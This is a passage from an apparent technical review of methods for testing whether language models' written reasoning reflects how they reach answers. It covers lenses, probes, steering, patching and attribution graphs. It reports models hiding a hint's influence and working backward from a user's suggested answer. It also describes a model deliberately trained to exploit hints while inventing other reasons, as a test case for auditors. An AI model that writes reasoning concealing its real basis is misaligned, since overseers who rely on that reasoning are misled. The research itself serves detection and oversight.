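The tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer:

scores = *W* · norm(*A*(*ℓ*) *h*(*t*, *ℓ*) + *b*(*ℓ*))

Belrose and colleagues fit *A* and *b* on ordinary text, without needing correct answers, so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities at the same position. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA 13B, so the tuned lens can serve as a second check when comparing a model before and after training. However, the lens is trained to predict the next token, not to show an answer that the model will write a hundred tokens later.

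Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026. It measures how an activation affects what the model writes from that position onwards. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, in which each entry tells how far one output number moves when one input number moves slightly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, give the formula as

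*J*(*ℓ*) = average over texts and positions *t* of Σ ∂*h*(*t*′, *L*)/∂*h*(*t*, *ℓ*), summed over *t*′ ≥ *t*

scores = *W* · norm(*J*(*ℓ*) *h*(*t*, *ℓ*))

Here *L* is the last layer. The sum covers the current position and later ones, so a word can score highly even if the activation makes it likely only later in the text. Wang and colleagues estimated the average from 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

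Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the logit lens and the J-lens on prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used Gemma-3-4B-it, a 4-billion-parameter chat model with 34 layers, and 25 prompts about American cities that the model completed correctly. At the city's name, the state was among the J-lens's top five words from layer 7 (the median), but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. The model needs "Texas" later to produce "Austin", although "Texas" is not the word that follows "Dallas".

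Because the J-lens averages over texts, it works less well for words with several meanings. Zahedi and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for a word's antonym or translation. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked that word only about 200th at its own token, and words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. The effects of a word like "flat" vary with its meaning in each text, so they partly cancel in the average. This is less of a problem for names, which mean much the same thing everywhere.

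Their edits also show that a word can be readable where the model doesn't use it. From layer 23, the J-lens read the state's name at the last token of the prompt as well as at the city. When they replaced the "Texas" component with "California" at "Dallas", and made similar swaps for other cities, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. When they made the same swaps at the last token, the model gave the new capital in at most 8%.

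### Choosing between a lens and a probe

A lens works on a single question and needs no labelled answers. It therefore suits open-ended questions where each answer is a different word, whereas a probe can only choose among the classes in its training data. Because the lens isn't trained on the task, it can't memorise associations between questions and answers. An easy control is to check how the lens ranks a wrong answer.

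A probe works better than a lens when the model doesn't store the answer as a word. On the sports questions, a model might represent the mismatch between Messi and free throws along a direction that has little to do with the output row for "implausible". A probe could learn that direction from examples, but a lens would show nothing, so a blank lens reading is weak evidence that the model has no early answer.

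### Looking for the answer in the question

Zahedi and colleagues used both lenses to look for early answers in Gemma-3-4B-it. They gave it 100 questions of each of four types and had it reason step by step. Retrieval questions need one fact, such as the capital of a country. Multi-hop questions need two, such as the currency of the country where a celebrity was born. Serial questions require several deductions in a row or keeping track of a changing situation. Ordering questions require arranging objects based on clues. They analyzed the 258 questions that the model answered correctly.

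They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning. With 34 layers and dozens of tokens, a word has many chances to rank first, so they applied the same test to a plausible wrong answer, such as "Lisbon" when the right answer was "Madrid". If a question had several wrong answers, they used the one the lens ranked highest.

| Question type | Answered correctly | Right answer, logit lens | Right answer, J-lens | Wrong answer |
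|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

One prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is located, then tells the model to think step by step. At the question mark, the J-lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25, and the logit lens does so from layer 27. The model writes "Australia" only later, in its reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues chose a landmark outside the capital so that a lens ranking the capital first couldn't simply be showing the landmark's city.

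At the question mark, the model has not yet read the instruction to think step by step, and an answer is a natural continuation. The reading is good evidence that the model can get from the Opera House to Canberra in one pass, but weaker evidence that it relies on "Canberra" once it starts reasoning. Attention in layers 26 to 34 could carry the word to later positions, but Zahedi and colleagues did not edit these activations, and they say they have not shown that the model uses the early answer.

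The ordering result agrees with the probe results. Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on Logical Deduction, which uses similar puzzles, and Kudo and colleagues found almost no trace of answers that needed two or three operations. On ordering questions, the wrong answer was more readable than the right one. The question names every object, so the lenses probably pick up some of the names whether or not the model has solved the puzzle. Taking the best of several wrong answers would also make wrong answers appear more readable.

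The analysis leaves out the questions the model got wrong, so the other rates can't show whether the lenses detect the model's own answer or the correct one. Leaving them out may also raise the rates, especially for multi-hop questions, where the remaining 44 are probably the easier ones.

### When the answer becomes readable during the reasoning

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to get the probability of the correct answer's token at the end of each reasoning step. They gave each step two yes-or-no labels, one for whether this probability exceeded 0.3 and one for whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their main measure is the fraction of steps on which the two labels match.

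Suppose a model writes six steps, the lens reading rises above 0.3 at step 2 and stays above it, and the answer first appears in the text at step 6. The labels match only at steps 1 and 6, so the agreement is 2/6, or 33%. A second measure, the timing gap, is 6 − 2 = 4 steps.

Agreement averaged 61.9% across seven benchmarks and nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It varied more by benchmark than by model. The lowest agreement was 4.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on the planning puzzles in ProsQA, and the highest was 91.6%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on the knowledge questions in MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", which they interpret as text written after the model has settled on its answer.

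That interpretation goes further than the definition. A step counts as confabulated if the two labels disagree and the lens probability changes by less than 0.02 from the step before. This also covers steps where the text already contains the answer and the lens probability stays near zero. Gemma 3 27B compresses its output scores, which kept most of the detectors from firing, and all 5,880 of its mismatches were counted as confabulated. About 85% of confabulated steps came from responses in which the lens did not run at least two steps ahead of the text. Li and colleagues checked a subset of 1,704 confabulated steps and found that the answer never changed during them and had an average probability of 0.85. The pattern they describe clearly occurs, but 58% may overstate how common it is.

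They also tested whether the text at these steps was needed, using responses that showed only this kind of mismatch. Cutting the reasoning off at a confabulated step and asking for an answer gave accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off one or two steps away. The difference was 8.0 points on logical deduction but close to zero on MATH-500 (competition problems) and graduate-level science questions. When the answer takes real calculation, the lens reading doesn't seem to mark a point after which the text is useless.

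Agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and benchmark). Without ProsQA the correlation was +0.09, so the negative correlation reflects ProsQA more than reasoning in general.

Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. At 32 billion parameters, the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while confident disagreements between the lens and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. With MMLU-Pro excluded, average agreement was nearly the same before and after this training. Training can evidently change how the lens and the text disagree without making the text a better guide to when the answer became readable, although this training did not aim at faithfulness.

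Li and colleagues checked the logit lens against Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt and reads what the model then produces. Over 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. At middle layers, this happened on 24.4% of steps, and the reverse essentially never happened.

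A positive lens reading is therefore fairly trustworthy, and the answer may be present earlier than the lens detects it. Alternatively, Patchscopes may overestimate how early the answer is present, because the model processes the inserted activation further and might complete a calculation that was unfinished in the original run. The agreement rate also includes steps where both methods found nothing, and those steps are weak evidence of how well either method detects an answer.

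Missed answers can make the agreement scores too high or too low, so the scores are not necessarily lower bounds, as Li and colleagues conclude they are. In the six-step example, also finding the answer at step 1 would lower the agreement from 2/6 to 1/6. Finding a missed answer at a step after the text had revealed it would raise the score.

Their second check, a tuned lens, matched the logit lens on at least 99.2% of classifications. They fitted it on only 30 problems per setting, whereas Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens. With so little data, the tuned lens may have stayed close to the logit lens it was meant to check.

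### Hints that never appear in the text

Researchers can also use a lens to look for words other than the answer. Zaman and Srivastava looked for the words of a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, in responses that never mentioned the hint. They applied the logit lens to what attention adds at each layer, rather than to the whole residual stream, and recorded the positions where words like "Stanford" or "professor" ranked in the top five. These words tended to appear near the word "answer", after "however" and similar words, and at the start of numbered steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, they were strongest between layers 20 and 25. The analysis starts from positions where a hint word appeared, so it doesn't measure how often hints leave such traces.

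To find out whether the hint affects the answer through the text, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a direct and an indirect part. They first had the model reason about each question with and without the hint. They then mixed the pieces and measured *p*, the probability of the hinted option:

direct effect = average of *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

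indirect effect = average of *p*(original question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

In the indirect case, the model is given reasoning that it wrote under the hint's influence, but not the hint or any mention of it. The professor hint had a positive indirect effect for all three small models on all three datasets. This effect was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two datasets and smaller for Gemma 3 4B on two. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

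So an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the CoT, and Zaman and Srivastava therefore argue that such reasoning is not purely post-hoc. The indirect effect shows that the text can change the answer of a model that lacks the hint. But when the hint is present, the answer may already be fixed, and the same text may make no difference. Cox and colleagues' misleading arguments also changed many answers that didn't depend on the model's own reasoning. Comparing the two texts with the hint left in the question would be a more direct test. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge is another weakness, since it caught only 31% of the responses that mentioned the hint. They repeated two other faithfulness tests on responses with no hint words, and those findings held.

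Wang and colleagues compared models' activations with their written reasoning more broadly. They divided each chain into five phases, used the J-lens to express the activations in each phase as words, and placed the words of the written text in the same space. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the activations and the text changed in more similar ways across the phases in chains labelled faithful, particularly near the end. A classifier using J-lens features of the activations separated faithful from unfaithful chains with an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 for Qwen3-4B and 0.737 for Llama-3.1-8B (chance is 0.5). The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, respectively.

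But most of the chains came from other models. Wang and colleagues fed each finished chain through Qwen or Llama and recorded that model's activations, which can't show whether the model that wrote the chain already had an answer. On the benchmark with the highest scores, a chain that followed a misleading hint counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint, so the label depended on what the text said. The classifier may therefore detect unfaithful-looking text well without showing how the model that wrote it reached its answer.

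### Split numbers, option letters and associated words

A lens ranks single tokens, but many answers are longer. Some models split 4,898, the product of 62 and 79, into four digits. If "4" ranks first at the colon, the model may have only estimated 60 × 80 = 4,800. A probe for each digit would be more informative. The lens can also miss a number the model has already derived. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-14B wrote a derivation ending in "= 16" while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. At the next step, where the model stated that the minimum value was 16, the probability was 1.00. Li and colleagues suggest that in derivations the lens may capture commitment to the answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

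ProsQA has a similar problem with invented words such as "wumpus". When Li and colleagues removed the answer token's direction from a 32-billion-parameter model's activations, some outputs collapsed into repetitions of "ump" or "umpus", so the token was evidently only a fragment of a word. Several invented names could share that fragment, so the lens could rank it highly before the model had settled on one of them. This may partly explain ProsQA's low agreement scores of 4% to 37%.

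With multiple-choice questions, a model may encode the content of the answer before linking it to a letter. Li and colleagues' removal test suggests letters are poor targets. On the science questions, removing the answer's direction changed whether the final answer was correct in 0% to 10% of cases, compared with up to 55% on ProsQA. They suspect the model spreads such answers over many directions. A researcher could search for the option's wording as well as its letter.

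The hardest case is an answer that becomes readable only because the model associates it with something in the question. Mentioning Australia may be enough to make "Canberra" readable, whatever the question is. Zahedi and colleagues found a hint of this in 30 prompts about the capital of the country containing a given city. In 77% of them, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, which is consistent with the model having memorised a link between the city and the capital. Their wrong-answer control doesn't rule this out, because "Lisbon" is a capital but has no special connection to a question about Spain. A stricter control would keep the Opera House in the question but replace the country's capital with its largest city as the thing to name. If "Canberra" still ranked first at the question mark, the lens would be showing an association rather than an answer.

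## Testing whether the early answer is used: steering and patching

A probe or a lens can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent case in a 3-million-parameter model trained on an arithmetic game. The model combines six given numbers to reach a target, and backtracks when it hits a dead end. Near the end of its working, linear probes predicted whether its final answer would be right with an AUC of about 0.94. The researchers then steered the activations towards correctness in three ways: along the probes' directions, along differences of means, and along vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. None of these consistently improved the model's reasoning.

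A signal that the work is going well doesn't contain information about which numbers to multiply. Strengthening it may not help, even if the model uses it, perhaps to decide when to backtrack. An early answer is easier to test because it has an opposite. If a researcher pushes the activations from "plausible" towards "implausible" and the model still answers "plausible", the model may not be using the early answer. If the final answer changes, the edit affected it, though possibly not by changing the early answer.

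### Adding a vector

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations while it runs. Cox and colleagues reused the difference-of-means direction *w*(*ℓ*) from their probes, which points from "no" towards "yes". At each position *t* that they edited, they replaced the activation at one layer as follows:

*h*(*t*, *ℓ*) → *h*(*t*, *ℓ*) + *α* *w*(*ℓ*)

A positive *α* pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The layers above *ℓ* then process the edited activation as usual, and later positions read the result through attention.

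They steered at the layer where the probe had its highest AUC. But an edit can fail at a layer where the information is readable, as Zahedi and colleagues' swaps of state names showed, so it is safer to try several layers on a separate set of questions.

Since *w* is the difference between the average "yes" and average "no" activations at the colon, a strength of *α* = 1 would move one average exactly onto the other. Cox and colleagues used strengths from 2 to 20 in steps of 2, so even the weakest moved activations by twice that difference. Changes this large can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, and the answer may change simply because the model no longer works properly.

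The usual control is a random vector of the same length as *w* and at right angles to it. Suppose *w* is (3, 4), which has length 5. The vector (4, −3) also has length 5, and it is at right angles to *w* because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Adding it changes the activation by the same amount as adding *w*, but doesn't move it towards "yes" or "no". Each activation has thousands of numbers, so there are many such vectors, and Cox and colleagues drew a new one for each question.

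### Flipped answers and the text that came with them

Cox and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly, steered the model towards the wrong answer and counted how often its answer flipped. They ran the control on 50 random test questions, including some that the model had got wrong. Wrong answers are probably less stable, which would raise the control's flip rate and make the comparison stricter.

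Steering along the probe direction flipped more answers than the random-vector control for all five chat models on all four tasks. The gap was widest for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random vectors affected these larger models less. The control's flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, as one would expect if strong enough steering leaves the model guessing between two options.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed that steering flips answers in over half of cases. With two options, guessing alone would flip half of them, so the comparison with the control is more informative than the flip rate itself. The later version claims only that the direction influences the answer and is available before the reasoning, and leaves open whether steering changes an earlier commitment.

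Stronger steering also produced more responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. Cox and colleagues left these out of the flip rate, dropped any setting with fewer than 20 usable responses, and ended most runs before reaching the maximum strength. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are unusable and 30 of the other 40 have flipped. The flip rate is then 75%, although only 30% of all responses clearly flipped.

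To see what the models wrote when their answers flipped, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. They used three labels:

- **Confabulation** means that a false premise supports the new answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steered to approve of "telling on people", equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable.
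- **Non-entailment** means that the premises are true but don't support the conclusion. Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.
- **Hallucination** means that a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow either. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote about the "choyevness" of a phrase before approving of an action.

In a random sample of 200 flipped responses, the judge labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It mistakenly labelled the other five as sound. On a second pass it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. The sample pools all steering strengths, and the share of hallucinations rose with strength, so it may overstate how destructive weak steering is.

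Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because the model has to choose false premises that fit the imposed answer. That may be true of the whistleblowing example. But in another response labelled as confabulation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel". This looks more like a slip by a small model whose processing had been disturbed. Because the judge was given only flipped responses, any slip that led to the wrong answer would look as if the model had chosen it to support that answer. Sorting the control's flipped responses in the same way would show how often random damage produces apparent confabulation.

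### Steering before, during and after the reasoning

The main weakness of this experiment is that Cox and colleagues added the vector at every position after the prompt, including the tokens where the model states its answer, but never edited the colon, where they had found the early answer. The original signal therefore stayed in place while they added the same direction to the later tokens.

Steering may then flip the answer by acting directly on the final choice. The vector can't simply favour the letter A or B, because the order of the options varies. But just before the model writes the letter, the layers above the edited one could combine "implausible" with the list of options and select the matching letter. This would produce non-entailment, because the model would still state true premises but the vector would make it choose an answer that doesn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues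 initially used these cases to argue that the answer bypasses the written reasoning, but in the later version they concede that a direct effect on the answer tokens would explain the cases equally well.

Confabulation shows that steering also changes the text, but constant steering could do this even if the model doesn't normally rely on anything at the colon.

Separate runs would help distinguish these explanations. One would steer only at the colon, another only while the model writes its reasoning, and another only from the start of the answer phrase. Each run needs its own random-vector control because the number of additions differs between runs. For example, steering at the colon adds the vector once, while steering throughout a hundred tokens of reasoning adds it a hundred times.

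| Where steering alone flips the answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| At the colon | Information held before the reasoning can determine the answer |
| Only during the reasoning | The direction affects what the model writes, but changing it at the colon is not enough |
| Only at the answer | The vector biases the final choice, so the flips are no evidence for an early answer |
| Nowhere, although steering throughout works | The model recovers its original answer when the push stops, or needs a larger total push |

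If steering at the colon changed the final answer, a mediation analysis like Zaman and Srivastava's could show whether the influence passes through the written reasoning. The researcher would measure the indirect effect by pasting the steered run's reasoning into an unsteered run, and the direct effect by pasting the original reasoning into a run steered at the colon.

A failed intervention at the colon would be harder to interpret, because the model may also store the answer at earlier tokens of the question, which later positions can attend to directly. Steering all the tokens at the end of the question would cover more of these routes.

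A successful flip shows that the direction can change the answer, but the model may not normally rely on it. A researcher can test for reliance by removing the part of the activation that lies along *w* and checking whether the model still gives its usual answer. Comparisons of models before and after faithfulness training should also distinguish whether the direction can change the answer from whether the model relies on it.

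### Reasoning models and tool calls

In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, steering flipped barely more answers than the control did, even on Anachronisms, where the probe did well. They suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their text. If so, the early answer may be readable but mostly unused.

The method may also be at fault. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because they thought its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's feed-forward components, would need a different steering technique. They steered two other reasoning models instead, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and often succeeded.

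They studied how the model decides whether to call a tool. The model receives a request and a list of available functions, reasons about them, and then either calls one or replies in text. At the last position before the reasoning, linear probes predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The researchers took the difference of means at that position and added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. They tested 100 new examples in each steering direction. The table shows how many decisions flipped at the highest steering strength.

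| Model and mode | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

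As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues applied a true-or-false direction from an unrelated logic task, with activations of similar size, and it flipped no decisions. This control is better than a random vector in one respect, because the model uses such directions for something, but it doesn't show where the tool-call vector takes effect.

If the vector only biased the final decision, it should work about equally well with and without reasoning. Qwen3-4B flipped more often when it reasoned than in the rows without reasoning, so part of the effect probably builds up as it writes. The extra effect may come through the text itself, or it may come from steering more tokens.

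One request was to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available function set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it noted the same mismatch but still concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two language-model judges labelled the calls that steering induced in this model on When2Call. They agreed on a label in 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that the response had invented facts, parameter values or user intentions to support the call. The average length of the reasoning grew from 420 to 735 tokens when steering induced a call, and stayed at about 157 when it didn't.

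Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalising a decision imposed from outside. But the judges saw only the text, so they couldn't tell whether the invented support followed from the decision or led to it. The vector may also represent something other than a decision. BFCL compares requests that match an available function with requests that don't, so the difference of means could partly encode whether one of the tools fits. A model that treats the volume control as suitable might then reason its way to the call, in which case the text would help produce the decision despite starting from a false premise.

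### Steering the options of a multiple-choice question

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, locates the early answer more precisely. In models from three families, it finds a direction that represents whether an option is correct. The direction appears in the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. Steering with this direction makes the model write false reasoning in support of the chosen option.

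These positions are useful because they come before the reasoning. Steering only these positions would not directly change the answer tokens, so it could affect the answer only through later activations or the text. Having several options also makes the test harder to pass by chance, since with four options a model reduced to guessing would pick the steered one only a quarter of the time.

The paper reports less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which agrees with the probe results on multi-step sums. If a model hasn't calculated anything by the end of an option, it has little basis for marking that option as correct.

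### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run:

*h*(target run, *t*, *ℓ*) → *h*(source run, *s*, *ℓ*)

Patching copies an activation that the model itself produced, so it avoids some of the distortion of strong steering. But the copied activation contains everything the model had encoded at that position, not just the answer.

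Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used patching to find out what the activations of written reasoning contain. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the activation at one reasoning token from a late layer into the same layer of the direct-answer run, at the last prompt position, and let the model continue. If the model gave the correct answer, they counted the activation as "recovering". They repeated this for every reasoning token, up to 400 per question.

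On average, patching recovered the answer with 17% of activations for Llama and 28% for Qwen. These figures are easy to misread because the direct-answer runs were often correct without a patch.

| Task | Llama, unpatched accuracy | Llama, recovering activations | Qwen, unpatched accuracy | Qwen, recovering activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0.4% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 9% | 26% | 20% | 30% |
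| Logical deduction, three objects | 51% | 17% | 76% | 29% |
| Sports | 74% | 15% | 70% | 39% |
| Average of 25 tasks | 46% | 17% | 52% | 28% |

Compared with no patch, patching in a random activation from the reasoning makes a correct answer more likely on arithmetic but less likely on the other tasks shown. One reason for the drop is that the patch may start the model mid-sentence, in a sentence that never reaches an answer, which the researchers count as a failure. The arithmetic rows are therefore the clearest evidence that activations from the reasoning add something useful.

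The patched activations may help the model begin the calculation rather than give it the result. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had earlier patched the same two models on GSM8K, across the full range of layers, in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0% for Llama). Those from verbs also did better than those from the numbers in the sums (41.8% against 13.2%). If the activations mainly carried a finished answer, we would expect the later ones to do best. The model also needed more room to generate text after early patches, which suggests that it was still working out the solution.

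Mehrafarin and colleagues found at least one successful patch for over 99% of questions, including many that the model got wrong with its own reasoning. But a typical Llama response allowed about 3,000 attempts across tokens and layers, so this shows only that a helpful activation exists somewhere. When they replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still worked, so the successes weren't purely an effect of disturbing the model.

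Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question by averaging its recovering activations and subtracting half the average of its failed ones. They turned the last prompt activation of the direct-answer run to point in that direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, higher than with full reasoning (69% and 77%). The models wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with roughly 200 to 250 with full reasoning.

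This doesn't show that the models could have answered so well by themselves. The researchers used the correct answer to decide which activations counted as recovering, so on a multiple-choice question the direction may just contain the right letter. Averaging the directions within a task removed the gain, leaving 46% and 50%. One would expect this if each direction carried the answer to one question.

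The arithmetic tasks are again more informative, because the models still wrote out short calculations. Llama used 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on multi-step arithmetic, compared with 179 and 140 under ordinary reasoning. Much of the usual text was evidently unnecessary, but the models still did part of the calculation in the steps they wrote.

Both studies copy activations from written reasoning, so they can't show whether the model had an answer before it wrote that reasoning. To test this, a researcher would copy the activation at the colon from a question with the opposite answer and let the model write new reasoning. Kudo and colleagues came close to this test when they patched activations in the question, but they kept the written text fixed.

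### Copying selected features

A sparse autoencoder lets a researcher copy only part of an activation. It is a small network that converts the activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and large feature values. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, so swapping a few features changes less than swapping the whole activation.

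Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, applied this to GSM8K problems in two older models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. One prompt contained three worked examples before the problem, and the other contained only the problem. The researchers moved features from the prompt with examples into the run without them, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

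Δ log *P* = log *P*(answer after the swap) − log *P*(answer before the swap)

In the larger model, swapping just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2 in one setting. If the logarithm is natural, the answer became about 25 times as likely, though it could still be very unlikely. In the smaller model, the swaps didn't reliably help and often did harm. Swapping randomly chosen features often worked better than swapping those that differed most between the two prompts, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that useful information is spread across many features.

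Another possible explanation is that the features only made the model more likely to write a number next, right or wrong, since the worked examples were the same for every problem. Measuring the probability of a wrong number alongside the right one would test this. Chen and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for the two prompts. Unless they used a single one for both sides of the swap, feature 17 in one autoencoder would have no particular relation to feature 17 in the other, which could help explain why randomly chosen features did so well.

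They made the swap at layer 2 of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, so the result concerns how worked examples in a prompt affect an early layer. It does not show whether the model works out its answer before or during its own reasoning.

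## Measuring how much the answer depends on the question and on the reasoning

Steering and patching test whether changing an activation changes the answer. Attribution starts from an answer the model has already given and estimates how much each earlier token, or each feature of the model's activations, contributed to it. If most of the contribution comes from the question and little from the written reasoning, the model probably didn't base its answer on that reasoning.

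### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, produced individual outputs. They trained a network to replace the model's feed-forward neurons with 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they ran this replacement with the original model's attention patterns and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

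The researchers could then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. In the resulting attribution graph, the nodes are features and the edges are these contributions. They removed the weak nodes and edges, grouped related features by hand, and tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

In one prompt, a user asked Claude to compute the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. In the graph, the 0.8 traces back to the user's 4 and to the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had apparently divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. With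 23,423 in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, so a reader who checked only roughly might have accepted 0.8.

The model behaved differently when the calculation was the square root of 0.64. The graph shows the model taking the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

In the cosine case, the prompt supplied the answer and the model wrote its reasoning to fit. But the final answer may still have depended on the written step. Once "0.8" is in the text, the model can get 4 by multiplying, without using the user's suggestion again.

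Attribution can also lead back to a position before the text being studied. When Claude wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break before the second line began. Replacing them with a feature for "green" affected the last word only when the researchers made the change at that line break. This resembles the test at the colon that Cox and colleagues didn't run. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. A rhyme is also much simpler to hold in advance than the result of several calculations.

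These graphs take a lot of work, and they gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find when they chose the cosine prompt, and an auditor usually wouldn't.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The model got 98% right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint. They then used feature networks trained on the original Gemma as anomaly detectors. The trained model gives auditors a known case of reasoning that omits the source of the answer, although a fault trained in on purpose may be easier to find than an accidental one.

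### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Attributing the answer to whole stretches of text takes less compute. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, by Jinghan Jia, Joe Benton and Eric Easley, divides a response into the prompt *P*, the reasoning *C* and the answer *A*. It treats reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer goes from *P* to *C* to *A*. This requires three properties.

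The reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H*(*A* | *C*) = −Σ *p*(*a* | *C*) ln *p*(*a* | *C*), summed over possible answers *a*

The entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when two answers are equally likely, and 0.33 nats when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Full working for 62 × 79 is sufficient because a reader can get the answer, 4,898, from the last line.

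The reasoning *C* is complete if the prompt *P* gives almost no further information about the answer *A* once we know *C*, written *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. For example, the reasoning is incomplete if a professor's hint in the prompt changes the answer but not the reasoning.

The reasoning is necessary if changing it would change the answer. If a model recalls 4,898 and ignores its working, its reasoning is sufficient but not necessary. Completeness alone can also be trivial, because if a model answers "yes" to everything, the prompt can't add any information about its answer.

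Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate reference model, so a model doesn't have to judge its own reasoning. However, low entropy shows only that the reference model is confident in some answer, which may not be the one the original model gave. If the working ends in 4,898 and the original model then answers 5,000, the reference model may be confident in 4,898, and the reasoning would still score well.

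### Masking the question or the reasoning

To estimate completeness, Jia and colleagues run the model again on the finished text, but with a mask that prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question. To estimate necessity, they prevent the answer tokens from attending to the reasoning instead. They compare the answer probabilities with and without each mask using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

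*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))

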